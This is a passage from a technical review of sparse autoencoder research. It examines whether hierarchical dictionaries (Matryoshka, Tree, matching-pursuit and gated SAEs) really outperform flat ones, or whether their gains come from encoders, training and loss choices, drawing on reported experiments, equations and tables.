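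O'Neill and colleagues also trained flat dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. An ordinary SAE had a normalised squared error of 0.061 at an L0 of 35.7. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder reduced the error to 0.055 and the L0 to 31.1, even though 22 percent of the latents were dead, against 11 percent in the ordinary SAE. Reconstruction and sparsity therefore both improved while the dictionary stayed flat. The latents were also easier to interpret, with a median score of 0.83 against about 0.6, so a stronger encoder does not always make latents less meaningful. However, the ordinary SAE was an early type that used an L1 penalty, and a TopK baseline might have narrowed the difference.

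### What matching pursuit gains on real and synthetic activations

*From Flat to Hierarchical* compares matching pursuit with other SAEs on four vision models: SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a standard vision transformer. Every dictionary had 25 times as many atoms as the activations had dimensions. Matching pursuit explained more of the variance at comparable sparsity on all four models. Costa and colleagues see this as indirect evidence that matching pursuit finds features a linear encoder misses.

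They also report that the atoms in its dictionaries overlap more than those of ordinary SAEs, but that the atoms active on any one input overlap less. Both properties would be expected from the algorithm. Subtracting each contribution makes overlapping atoms less of a problem, and once one atom has been subtracted, little is left for a similar atom to reconstruct. Neither property requires the activations to be hierarchical.

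Costa and colleagues also tested whether matching pursuit can recover a known hierarchy. Their synthetic data had 20 concepts, including 11 at the top level, three of which had three children each. When concepts on the same level were not very similar, a ReLU SAE and a BatchTopK SAE absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the sibling relations until the similarity became high. This is good evidence that the method can represent a small tree, but it doesn't show that the method reconstructs well only where there is a tree. Costa and colleagues also say they did not intend to propose a superior SAE.

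On a language model, matching pursuit improved reconstruction without producing better features. Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, trained dictionaries of about 32,000 atoms on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with L0 values of about 85 and 265. Matching pursuit explained the most variance and the Matryoshka SAE the least. But when Chanin used 1 or 16 latents to classify text in more than 140 datasets, matching pursuit did worse than both the BatchTopK and the Matryoshka SAE. It also showed much more absorption. Chanin suggests that these results are related, since absorption is a way to reconstruct better at a given L0.

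The methods also used very different amounts of compute. Each step of matching pursuit takes as much compute as a full pass through an ordinary encoder, so a code with 85 latents takes the equivalent of 85 passes. Training took roughly a day for the slower versions and about two hours for an ordinary SAE.

The evidence that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps comes from an experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They varied the overlap between features in their synthetic benchmark by changing the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, since features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. They kept the number of features and the kind of trees the same, and all the SAEs had an L0 of 25. As the overlap grew, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, while every other design explained less. But matching pursuit's atoms and latents also matched the true features less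 well. The kind of hierarchy stayed the same throughout, so it cannot account for the rise in variance explained.

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a further experiment on the same benchmark, in which Anthropic's model Claude, working with little supervision, adapted an iterative encoder from a 2010 paper. The encoder computes a code, encodes what the reconstruction has missed, and adds a fraction of the result to the latents before selecting the largest latents again. A few rounds helped the latents detect the true features. With more than three rounds, the SAE tended to explain more variance but no longer detected those features well. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports mixed results on language models, where the setting that worked on the benchmark seems to fail.

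Even without a powerful encoder, an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong atoms. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a synthetic test with 3,200 atoms in which the SAEs' target L0 of 20 matched the true number of active features. BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs (the last of these learn a threshold for each latent) explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the test's two settings. Good reconstruction is therefore not a reliable sign of correct atoms, even when an SAE's target sparsity matches the true sparsity.

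### Measuring the encoder's share

Researchers can estimate the amortisation gap by keeping a trained dictionary and replacing its encoder with a slower, better one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this for the Gated SAE, their flat design with the better reconstruction–sparsity trade-off. Its L1 penalty acts only on the gate, and a separate calculation sets the size of the active latents, so the penalty does not shrink them.

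The Gated SAE's lead was not due to a larger dictionary. The researchers gave the ordinary SAEs 50 percent more atoms because the Gated SAE's training loss takes about 50 percent more compute. Correcting the shrinkage does not fully explain the lead either. When they froze an ordinary SAE's directions and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent, the shrinkage disappeared but most of the difference in reconstruction remained.

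They then replaced both encoders with gradient pursuit, a refinement of matching pursuit. With this change, the best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best ordinary one. Most of the difference between the two dictionaries' results with their own encoders therefore came from the amortisation gap, not the atoms. Gradient pursuit does not guarantee the best code, so the amortisation gaps measured with it are lower bounds.

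The same experiment showed that training was incomplete. With 10 active latents per code, dictionaries trained at an L0 of about 100 did better than those trained at about 10, so training at the test sparsity had not found the best atoms for that sparsity.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that sharing weights between the gate and the size calculation gave slightly better results than training two independent sets. The containment argument applies here too, because an encoder with independent weights can copy any encoder with shared ones, so its best possible result is at least as good. Its slightly worse results must have come from training or generalisation. A restriction can therefore help a trained network even though it cannot improve the optimum, and this one has nothing to do with relations between concepts.

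Researchers could make the same substitution in a Tree SAE or a gated two-level SAE, using one pursuit algorithm for the hierarchical dictionary and its flat baseline. They would need to report the hierarchical dictionary's error with and without the gating rule. If its lead vanished when both dictionaries got equally good codes, the lead would have come from the encoder. If the lead remained, it would come from the atoms, and researchers would next need to find out how training had produced them.

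### Dead latents and extra losses

An atom that never makes it into the top $k$ gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it cannot improve and remains dead. A dictionary of 20,000 atoms with a tenth of them dead reconstructs with only 18,000. Gao and colleagues addressed this in TopK SAEs with an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones have missed:

$$\big\|(x - \hat{x}) - D_{\text{dead}}\,f_{\text{dead}}\big\|_2^2 .$$

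Here $D_{\text{dead}}$ contains the dead atoms and $f_{\text{dead}}$ the largest of their latents before TopK removes them.

This loss suits a Matryoshka SAE less well because a dead atom among the first 128 should help a small prefix, whose error is much larger than the whole dictionary's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each prefix its own auxiliary loss, which trains its dead atoms on the error left by that prefix. With the same nested dictionaries and synthetic data, this change reduced the number of dead atoms and produced better SAEs, particularly at low L0. So changing only how dead atoms are revived could change the result of a comparison between a Matryoshka SAE and a flat one.

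Even with this change, Matryoshka SAEs had more dead latents than flat BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 15. These latents fired occasionally, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take as a sign that training had settled into a poor local minimum. Matching-pursuit SAEs had no dead latents in any of their experiments, which gives that design another advantage unrelated to hierarchy.

Other hierarchical designs also treat dead atoms differently from their baselines. The Tree SAE moves them, and in the original test of the gated two-level SAE, only the flat baseline had an auxiliary loss. Each choice may be sensible for its design, but it changes how many atoms take part in the reconstruction.

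The Tree SAE's moves left almost no atoms dead, but the number of dead atoms does not show how much the moves improved reconstruction, if at all. To attribute the Tree SAE's lead to its tree, we would want to compare the variance it explains with and without the moves, and to compare it with a flat baseline that has equally few dead atoms.

Losses on partial reconstructions also change the path of training. In Claude's experiments, it helped to block most of the gradients that the early atoms of a Matryoshka SAE receive from larger prefixes. The first 128 atoms no longer received gradients from the prefixes of 512 and 2,048, but still received them from the full dictionary of 4,096. It also helped to start with more active latents than the target and reduce their number during training, which fits the finding that dictionaries trained at a higher L0 can be better at a low L0. Neither change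 alters which codes the finished dictionary can use.

### Better frontiers without a tree

Training a single dictionary for many sparsity budgets can also improve its frontier. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, call their method HierarchicalTopK. Let $\hat{x}_j$ be the reconstruction from only the $j$ largest latents. The loss is the average error over all budgets up to $K$:

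$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2 .$$

The only hierarchy here is that the ten largest latents include the five largest. The finished dictionary is flat because no atom has a parent and atoms can be active in any combination.

Balagansky and colleagues trained one such dictionary with 65,536 atoms on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using a billion tokens and $K = 128$. They compared it with TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 active latents, and with several JumpReLU SAEs. The single dictionary matched or surpassed them all across the range. Its automated interpretability scores were almost the same at 128 active latents as at 32, while those of the separately trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs tended to fall.

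A TopK SAE trained for 64 latents minimises only the error at 64, whereas HierarchicalTopK is trained to balance the errors at 128 sparsity levels. With the same encoder and number of atoms, the TopK SAE's best possible error at 64 therefore cannot be higher than HierarchicalTopK's. Where HierarchicalTopK does better, training must have left the TopK SAE further from its optimum. Any hierarchical dictionary whose loss also includes the error of partial reconstructions, such as the Tree SAE, might gain in a similar way.

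The benefit depends on how many budgets the loss includes. Scoring every eighth budget worked as well as scoring all 128, but scoring only every 64th gave clearly worse reconstruction below 128 latents. Balagansky and colleagues tested one language model and one text collection, so the size of the gain for other models or texts is unknown.

The Switch SAE resembles a gated hierarchy more closely. It divides the atoms among several small SAEs, called experts (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*). A router sends each activation to one expert, which reconstructs it alone. Atoms from different experts can therefore never be active together, which rules out many combinations. But the router contributes no general atom to the reconstruction, and no atom is another's parent.

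On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Mudide and colleagues compared Switch SAEs with a TopK SAE of 24,576 atoms. When each expert had that many atoms, the compute per activation was about equal, and Switch SAEs with two, four or eight experts had a better frontier. But their dictionaries were also larger, which lowers $E(\mathcal{C})$ itself. When all the experts together had 24,576 atoms, the Switch SAEs used far less compute, but the constraint made their reconstruction slightly worse than the TopK SAE's. Mudide and colleagues suggest that experts have to duplicate atoms, and found that 5 to 10 percent of a Switch SAE's atoms had a near-copy, compared with none in the TopK SAE.

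A better reconstruction–sparsity frontier at equal compute would be a poor reason to conclude that GPT-2's activations fall into eight separate families. It would be an equally poor reason to conclude that the activations are hierarchical if each group also had a parent atom.

### Progressive recovery in CLIP

In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) train a Matryoshka SAE for CLIP with a loss very similar to HierarchicalTopK's, but they draw a stronger conclusion from it. They reconstruct each activation with the largest 1, 2, 4, 8 and more latents, doubling the number up to the size of the dictionary, and add up the weighted errors. Like HierarchicalTopK, their SAE has no links between parents and children.

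They report a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than ReLU and TopK SAEs, but the codes are not sparse in the sense used for language models. At test time the method drops TopK and keeps every positive latent. Even the version weighted towards sparser codes activates about 17 percent of its 6,144 latents, or roughly 1,050, for activations with 768 entries. It leaves only 0.7 percent of the variance unexplained, but 1,050 suitable atoms could reconstruct any such activation exactly.

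To verify that the Matryoshka SAE learns hierarchical structure, Zaigrajew and colleagues use a test called progressive recovery. They order an activation's latents by size and reconstruct the activation from more and more of them. TopK SAEs trained with 32 or 64 latents stop improving soon after reaching those numbers. The Matryoshka SAE starts slightly behind the 32-latent version but soon overtakes it and continues to improve.

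This result follows closely from the training loss. A dictionary trained to reconstruct from 1, 2, 4 and more latents should do well when tested with different numbers of latents, whatever the data look like. HierarchicalTopK, which has no tree, also reconstructs well throughout its range of budgets. Matching pursuit's error never rises as latents are added, because each step subtracts the square of the new latent's activation from the squared error. Even the ReLU SAEs in Zaigrajew and colleagues' own test kept improving. Progressive recovery is therefore about as likely without a hierarchy as with one, so it is almost no evidence for a hierarchy.

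How strongly a latent activates doesn't measure how general its concept is. For a picture filled by a corgi, the "corgi" latent could well activate more strongly than the "dog" latent. To show a coarse-to-fine order, one would have to check that the first latents used represent broader concepts than the later ones, and that the broader latents stay active when the narrower ones activate.

### When a constraint helps because it fits

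Someone who believes that activations are hierarchical can accept all these results and still argue that easier optimisation is a consequence of the hierarchy, and therefore evidence for it. Training is difficult partly because so many sets of atoms could explain an activation. If children occur only with their parents, a gate rules out sets that are never needed, which leaves the encoder fewer wrong sets to choose from. On activations organised differently, the same gate would do harm by excluding useful sets.

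The objection is right that showing a lead comes from training does not rule out a hierarchy in the data, since both can be real. But some of the gains described here clearly do not depend on the design matching such a hierarchy. Subtracting overlaps helps with any correlated atoms, and a better encoder helped O'Neill and colleagues on independent features. A hierarchical design also does not always train easily on hierarchical data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data contained trees by construction, yet at low L0 the Matryoshka SAE had more dead latents than the flat one. The Matryoshka SAE has no gate, though, so this result does not show how a well-chosen gate would perform.

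The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when the hierarchy is removed from the data. Suppose a researcher trains a hierarchical and a flat dictionary, with equal budgets, on each of two synthetic datasets. Both datasets have the same feature directions and frequencies, but only one has the rule that a child feature can be active only when its parent is.

| Why the hierarchical dictionary leads | Data with trees | Data without trees |
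|---|---|---|
| Its constraint fits the data | It leads | Its lead disappears or reverses |
| It is easier to train on any data | It leads | It still leads |

If the lead shrank without disappearing, the difference in its size between the two datasets would estimate how much of it depended on the trees. To test whether that part came from the dictionaries or their encoders, the researcher could give both dictionaries the same pursuit encoder and see whether the difference remained.

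Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's generator suits this experiment because, when it adds trees, it can raise the children's initial firing probabilities to keep their final frequencies about the same. The published ablations include deeper trees, which hardly changed the ranking of the designs, but none removes the trees. A researcher cannot remove the hierarchy from real activations so cleanly and has to change the dictionary's tree instead, for example by shuffling which children belong to which parents.

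## What do held-out error and downstream loss add?

Held-out error is the reconstruction error on activations kept out of training. A hierarchical dictionary could do better than a flat one on these activations, despite the containment argument, because a tree that matches the data makes overfitting less likely. But SAEs usually train on so much data that this advantage would be small. Changes unrelated to hierarchy can improve downstream loss.

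### Fewer possible codes need less data

The relevant theory comes from compressive sensing, which studies how to recover a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. Suppose a signal $x$ has $N$ coefficients, only $K$ of them nonzero, and an instrument records $M$ random weighted sums of them, $y = \Phi x$. When $M$ is smaller than $N$, infinitely many signals agree with $y$. A recovery algorithm therefore has to know which sets of coefficients can be nonzero together. Let $m_K$ be the number of such sets. Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, start from a theorem by Blumensath and Davies. It guarantees, with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$, that a random $\Phi$ nearly preserves the length of every allowed signal if

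$$M \ge \frac{2}{c\,\delta^2}\Big(\ln(2m_K) + K\ln\frac{12}{\delta} + t\Big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest fraction by which measurement may change a signal's squared length, and $c$ is a constant. Only the term $\ln(2m_K)$ depends on how the nonzero coefficients are organised.

A flat model allows every set of $K$ coefficients, so the required number of measurements, $M$, grows like $K\log(N/K)$. Baraniuk and colleagues compare it with a binary tree in which a coefficient can be nonzero only if its parent is. The number of allowed sets, $m_K$, then has a bound that does not depend on $N$, and $M$ grows only like $K$. For $N = 1{,}024$ and $K = 26$, $\ln m_K$ is about 119 in the flat model and less than 37 in the tree. In simulations, the tree-based algorithm recovered tree-structured signals of this length almost perfectly from $3K$ measurements, while the standard version needed $5K$.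 In *Learning with Structured Sparsity*, Huang, Zhang and Metaxas (2009) develop a more general theory in which the saving depends on how many bits it takes to specify the active set.

These results concern measurements of a single signal in a known dictionary, not the number of examples needed to learn a dictionary. They still suggest that a tree should help an SAE when the evidence leaves many codes possible, because the tree rules some out in advance. The benefit would be smaller than for a binary tree with one root, because an SAE's tree has thousands of roots. The logarithm of the number of allowed sets of active atoms is about 318 for the gated two-level SAE with 32 active parents, one child each and 278,528 atoms, compared with about 597 for a flat dictionary with 64 active atoms.

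Even if a signal does not fit the tree at all, Baraniuk and colleagues can guarantee an error within a constant factor of the best tree-structured approximation's error, provided that $M$ rises to the number of measurements usually needed for flat sparsity. But that approximation may be poor, and further measurements will not improve it. When data are scarce, a hierarchical dictionary should therefore have an advantage only if its tree roughly fits the signals.

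### Missing pixels and noisy images

Jenatton and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, tested this idea on 8 × 8 pixel patches from photographs. They learned dictionaries from 50,000 intact patches and used 25,000 others to choose the settings. They then deleted 50 to 90 percent of the pixels from each of another 25,000 test patches, fitted a sparse code to the remaining pixels, and used the complete atoms to fill in the missing ones. They used an L1 penalty for the flat dictionaries and, for the hierarchical ones, penalized each atom as a group with all its descendants, which tends to set the coefficients of whole branches to zero. The trees had a single root and at most 401 atoms.

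| Missing pixels | Flat error | Tree error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.3 | 18.6 | 4% |
| 60% | 26.8 | 25.7 | 4% |
| 70% | 36.7 | 35.0 | 5% |
| 80% | 50.6 | 48.0 | 5% |
| 90% | 72.1 | 65.9 | 9% |

(The errors are mean squared errors multiplied by 100.)

The tree helped most when the most pixels were missing. With 90 percent missing, only about six of the 64 remain, and many sets of atoms fit six numbers equally well. At that level, the tree beat a flat dictionary with the same number of atoms at all 13 dictionary sizes tested. A follow-up, *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011), likewise concludes that hierarchy helps to reconstruct single patches when there is significant noise.

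Jenatton and colleagues did not match L0 in the experiment. They chose the strength of each penalty to give the best reconstruction on the validation patches, so the table compares prediction error, not the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. They also point out that learned atoms will "self-organize to match the prior". A lower error thus shows that some dictionary with tree-like codes predicts image patches well, but not that the patches contained that particular tree before training.

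Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by using atoms that cannot adapt. Wavelets are fixed patterns at several scales, and they form a tree in which a coarse pattern's children cover the same area in finer detail. The wavelets in this experiment are perpendicular, so the best code with $K$ coefficients for a clean image keeps the $K$ largest, and no tree rule can improve on it. Jenatton and colleagues added noise to 12 standard images and compared two methods that penalise the number of nonzero coefficients, one of which also allows a coefficient to be nonzero only if its parent is. With one family of wavelets, this rule lowered the squared error by about 7 percent at the lowest noise level and about 17 percent at a level five times as high. Noise can make a single fine-scale coefficient large, but it seldom makes all its ancestors large too, so the tree rule discards many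 false coefficients. This is good evidence for hierarchy in images, since the gain comes from the constraint alone.

A hierarchy did not always help when data were scarce. Jenatton and colleagues also learned topics from 1,425 newsgroup postings with a vocabulary of 13,312 words, then trained a classifier to tell two newsgroups apart. The flat and hierarchical dictionaries performed about equally well, although the hierarchical topics were easier to interpret.

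### How much data an SAE has

A dictionary can overfit only if it has many adjustable numbers relative to its data. For an SAE, each activation supplies $n$ numbers, and each atom has $n$ encoder weights and $n$ decoder weights. With $T$ activations and $m$ atoms, and ignoring biases, the number of data values per parameter is

$$\frac{T\,n}{2\,n\,m} = \frac{T}{2m}.$$

The width of the language model cancels out. The gated SAE requires a separate parameter count because its children work in small subspaces, and the image dictionary has no encoder weights.

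| Dictionary | Training vectors | Atoms | Values per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image patches | 50,000 | up to 401 | at least 125 |
| Forest SAE, largest level | 100 million | 16,384 | 3,100 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 500 million | 65,536 | 3,800 |
| Gated two-level SAE | 1 billion | 278,528 | 6,100 |
| Flat baseline for the gated SAE | 1 billion | 16,384 | 30,500 |

In ordinary linear regression with $r$ values per parameter, the error on new data exceeds the training error by a fraction of roughly $2/r$. For the Matryoshka SAE, that would be 0.05 percent. This SAE leaves about 30 percent of the variance unexplained, so the gap between its training and held-out error would be under 0.0002 in variance explained. The difference between the Matryoshka and flat SAEs is 0.02. The estimate of the gap is only accurate to an order of magnitude, because an SAE also learns which atoms to use, and activations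 from the same text resemble one another. But even a gap 20 times as large would be too small to explain the difference between the two SAEs.

Many SAEs also train on each activation only once, so the loss on a new batch, computed before the weights change, is already a held-out error. A separate test set matters more when training repeats its data. Muchane and colleagues repeated theirs four times, and Grandien and colleagues, working with images, did so at least 30 times. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies SAEs to a model of patients' disease histories, separates its data carefully. It trains the SAEs only on the training split, evaluates checkpoints on the validation split, and reserves the test split for later analysis.

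In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary flat SAEs with 46,080 atoms on activations from GPT-2 small, using between 50,000 and 800,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. The trade-off between L0 and downstream loss was nearly the same with 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 passages. It was clearly worse with 50,000, but that dictionary also received fewer weight updates, so it did not necessarily overfit.

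Training problems can go unnoticed when held-out error is low, and overfitting is not the only possible cause of high held-out error. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports validation loss for TopK SAEs trained without reusing any data. For the sparser SAEs, adding atoms had no measurable effect on this loss, possibly because many of the atoms were dead.

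### Held-out tests that would be harder

To test whether a tree helps with scarce data, a researcher could train both kinds of dictionary on one million activations instead of 500 million. The Matryoshka SAE would then have fewer than eight training values per parameter. The researcher should repeat the small sample until both dictionaries have had their usual number of updates, so that the test doesn't mix overfitting with unfinished training. If the tree fits the activations, the hierarchical dictionary should do better relative to the other one as the sample shrinks. Any restriction could produce some improvement, though, so the comparison also needs a dictionary whose tree has arbitrary parents.

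Rare concepts test how well a dictionary learns from few examples, even in a large training run. At an L0 of 40, an average atom of the Matryoshka SAE fires on about 305,000 of the 500 million training tokens, but a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens has only 50 examples. Suppose the concept is a rare breed of dog. A dictionary with a separate "dog" atom can learn that atom from all dogs and has to learn only what distinguishes the breed from the 50 examples, whereas a dictionary that absorbs "dog" into every breed has to learn both parts from those 50. The difference would barely change the average error over all tokens, so researchers would have to report the error on rare concepts separately.

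The closest test to the missing-pixel experiment would be to hide most of an activation's entries, fit the latents to the rest, and measure the error on the hidden entries. In an ordinary held-out test, the encoder receives the whole activation it has to reconstruct, so it has no missing entries to predict. An SAE's encoder expects a complete vector, so a researcher would have to replace it with the same pursuit algorithm for both dictionaries. Revealing only $M$ random weighted sums of the entries would reproduce the compressive-sensing problem itself, and the theory predicts that a well-fitting tree needs a smaller $M$.

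Testing a dictionary on a different kind of text would show whether the relations it has learned are stable. A corgi is a dog in any text, but two topics that often occur together in web pages may not do so elsewhere. SAEs can fail under much milder changes. Braun and colleagues cite work by Anders and Bloom in which SAEs trained on contexts of one length did not generalise to longer ones. If a gate reflects a coincidental pattern in the training text, it will exclude combinations of features that occur in the new text, and the hierarchical dictionary's error should rise more than the flat one's.

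### Worse reconstruction, similar next-token loss

Bussmann and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less variance than its flat baseline but had downstream loss comparable to that of the competing designs, especially at larger L0 values. They suggest that Matryoshka SAEs "may be learning more meaningful features" that better capture the model's internal representations.

The same result would follow if the additional errors lay in directions to which the network is insensitive. Let $e = \hat{x} - x$ be the reconstruction error. The effect on the output can be measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted next-token probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move apart. For small errors,

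$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} F(x)\, e,$$

where the matrix $F(x)$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Suppose there are two directions with sensitivities 4 and 0.04.

| | Error in the sensitive direction | Error in the insensitive direction | Squared error | Approximate KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.025 |
| Dictionary B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.180 |

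Dictionary B has a lower squared reconstruction error but changes the output seven times as much. The example involves no parent or child.

Braun and colleagues found an insensitive direction of this kind in GPT-2 small. Before layer 10, the activations vary most along a direction that mainly distinguishes the first token of a text from the rest. When they replaced this component at all later tokens with values from other texts, the KL divergence from the original output was only 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 leading directions of variance. An ordinary SAE still reproduced the component faithfully. It had 593 atoms in a cluster that pointed partly away from this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's output had two. A dictionary that stopped representing such a component would explain less variance but barely increase next-token loss.

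Large L0 values are important in the Matryoshka result, which suggests another explanation. As L0 rises, every design's next-token loss approaches that of the intact model, so differences between designs become harder to see. It would help to compare the Matryoshka SAE with a flat SAE that explains the same variance, probably one with a slightly lower L0. If the Matryoshka SAE had a lower next-token loss in that comparison, this would show that its errors do less harm, but not that hierarchy is the reason.

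Even then, the loss would be weak evidence about the atoms, because it depends on the dictionary only through the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. For instance, at an L0 of 0.3, the faithful and absorbed dictionaries in the animal–bird example would have identical downstream loss.

### Flat dictionaries trained on the network's output

An improvement in downstream loss need not come from hierarchy, since Braun and colleagues showed that changing the training target of a flat dictionary is enough. Their *end-to-end* SAE is trained to preserve the language model's output instead of reconstructing the activation. During training it passes $\hat{x}$ through the rest of the frozen model and minimises the KL divergence from the original output, plus an L1 penalty on the latents. Since the altered model might produce the right output through different computations, they also trained a second flat version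 that has to match the original activations at later layers.

On GPT-2 small, at L0 values between 50 and 300, either version raised next-token loss less than 45 percent as much as an ordinary SAE did. Giving the ordinary SAE more atoms or twice as much data did not noticeably narrow the gap. The following three SAEs for layer 6 have roughly similar losses.

| What training matches | L0 | Live atoms | Rise in next-token loss | Length of reconstruction relative to original |
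|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

(The lengths leave out the first token of each text.)

The output-trained SAE needs fewer than half as many latents as the ordinary one, but its reconstructions are less than a third as long as the originals, so it would score very poorly on squared error. These short vectors can still produce nearly the right output because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before using it.

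Its atoms also changed considerably from one random seed to another, while those of the other two types were stable. Many different sets of atoms can evidently produce almost the same output, so a low downstream loss is weak evidence that the network itself uses any particular set.

Changing the training target can even make atoms more general. The ordinary SAE had separate atoms for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "stop by". The version trained on the output and later activations had atoms that responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. This version was trained without a nested loss, though a reader who saw only its atoms might attribute their generality to one.

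However, general-looking atoms do not rule out absorption. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a mixture of KL divergence and squared error from the start. These SAEs did notably worse on absorption and several other SAEBench tests than SAEs trained mainly on squared error, despite similar next-token losses. Unlike Braun and colleagues' SAEs, they were also trained to reconstruct the activation at their own layer, so the two findings are not in direct conflict. Karvonen also allows that end-to-end SAEs might be more faithful to the network's computation but harder to interpret with current tests.

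Much of the difference in downstream loss may come from an error that a short final training stage can reduce. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error for most of a 500-million-token run, then added the KL term for the last 25 million tokens. This final stage removed 20 to 50 percent of the rise in next-token loss. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights, the smallest tested, achieved more than half of that improvement, and combining different kinds of correction added little. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an easily corrected source of error. The Matryoshka SAE might have less of this error than its competitors. One could check by giving it and its flat baseline the same final stage. If the flat SAE then had the lower loss, the earlier tie would not have shown that the Matryoshka SAE's atoms were more meaningful.

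### Equal error can preserve different information

In the end-to-end experiments, reconstruction error and downstream loss changed together. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) held reconstruction error almost constant. "Decoder" here means a linear readout that predicts some quantity from an activation, not the decoder of the SAE. Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and L0 but preserve different readouts. For example, one reconstruction of the activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ might stretch the first to $(1.5, 0)$, while another stretches the second to $(0, 1.5)$. Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per activation, but each distorts a readout that the other leaves intact.

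To control which readouts survive, Deshpande adds a term to the training loss. For a batch of $n$ activations, stacked as the rows of $X$, the predictions of the best ridge regression (a linear fit with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights) for any target $y$ are $K_X\,y$, where

$$K_X = X\big(X^{\top}X + n\lambda I\big)^{-1}X^{\top}.$$

The new term estimates the size of $K_X - K_{\hat{X}}$, the difference between predictions from a regression fitted to the original activations and from one fitted to their reconstructions.

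Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs, all with flat dictionaries, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Both SAEs in a pair started from the same weights, but only one was trained with the new term. Each had 16,384 atoms and a target L0 of 32, and was trained on 100 million tokens. On held-out activations, the new term reduced the distortion of readouts by 10.6 to 11.4 percent, while the squared error fell by at most 0.3 percent.

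The new term brought the network's output on ordinary web text closer to the original, lowering the KL divergence by 1 to 3 percent, but it also lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on a task in which the model has to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. An average next-token loss can therefore hide damage to specific abilities, and the Matryoshka SAE's comparable loss on general text could hide the same problem.

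A more specific measurement would remove one latent at a time. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) extends Braun and colleagues' use of KL divergence by recording how much the divergence grows when a single latent is removed. If a dictionary represents a corgi with separate "dog" and "corgi" atoms, removing only the "dog" contribution would test whether later layers use it. In an absorbed dictionary, the "corgi" atom contains the "dog" direction, so the same test would have to remove that direction from the reconstruction, whichever atoms supply it.

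## Does description length favour the hierarchical dictionary?

L0 counts every active latent equally, even when another latent already makes it predictable. Counting bits can correct for this, and Ayonrinde and colleagues expect hierarchical dictionaries to benefit. In their animal–bird example, the hierarchical code is shorter. But the reduction comes from how the latents are encoded as bits, and a flat dictionary can achieve the same reduction.

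### Bits instead of latents

Suppose a sender wants to transmit many activations to a receiver who will accept a small error. In a *two-part code*, the sender transmits the decoder once and then the latents for each activation. The *description length* is the total number of bits sent. A larger dictionary makes the first part longer but may shorten the second. The principle of minimum description length (MDL) favours the model with the smallest total.

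Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing SAEs this way. A researcher fixes an acceptable error, trains a range of SAEs that meet it, rounds their latents as coarsely as the error allows, and picks the SAE that needs the fewest bits. With enough activations, the decoder's share of the cost per activation becomes small, so they leave it out. For a dictionary of $D$ atoms and latents of $B$ bits each, the cost per activation is then at most roughly

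$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

because naming one atom out of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use the example of a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 atoms and an L0 of 65. At 7 bits per latent, it needs $65 \times (7 + 14.6) \approx 1{,}405$ bits per token. Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could contain a separate atom for every possible text of 128 tokens. Its L0 would be 1, but naming the atom would take $128 \times \log_2 50{,}257 \approx 1{,}999$ bits. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case because, as they confirm in the discussion below their online post, they multiplied 1,999 by 7. Their formula adds the 7, which gives 2,006. The SAE has the shortest code either way, but the comparison favours it, because it explains only 93 percent of the variance while the other two codes lose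 almost nothing.

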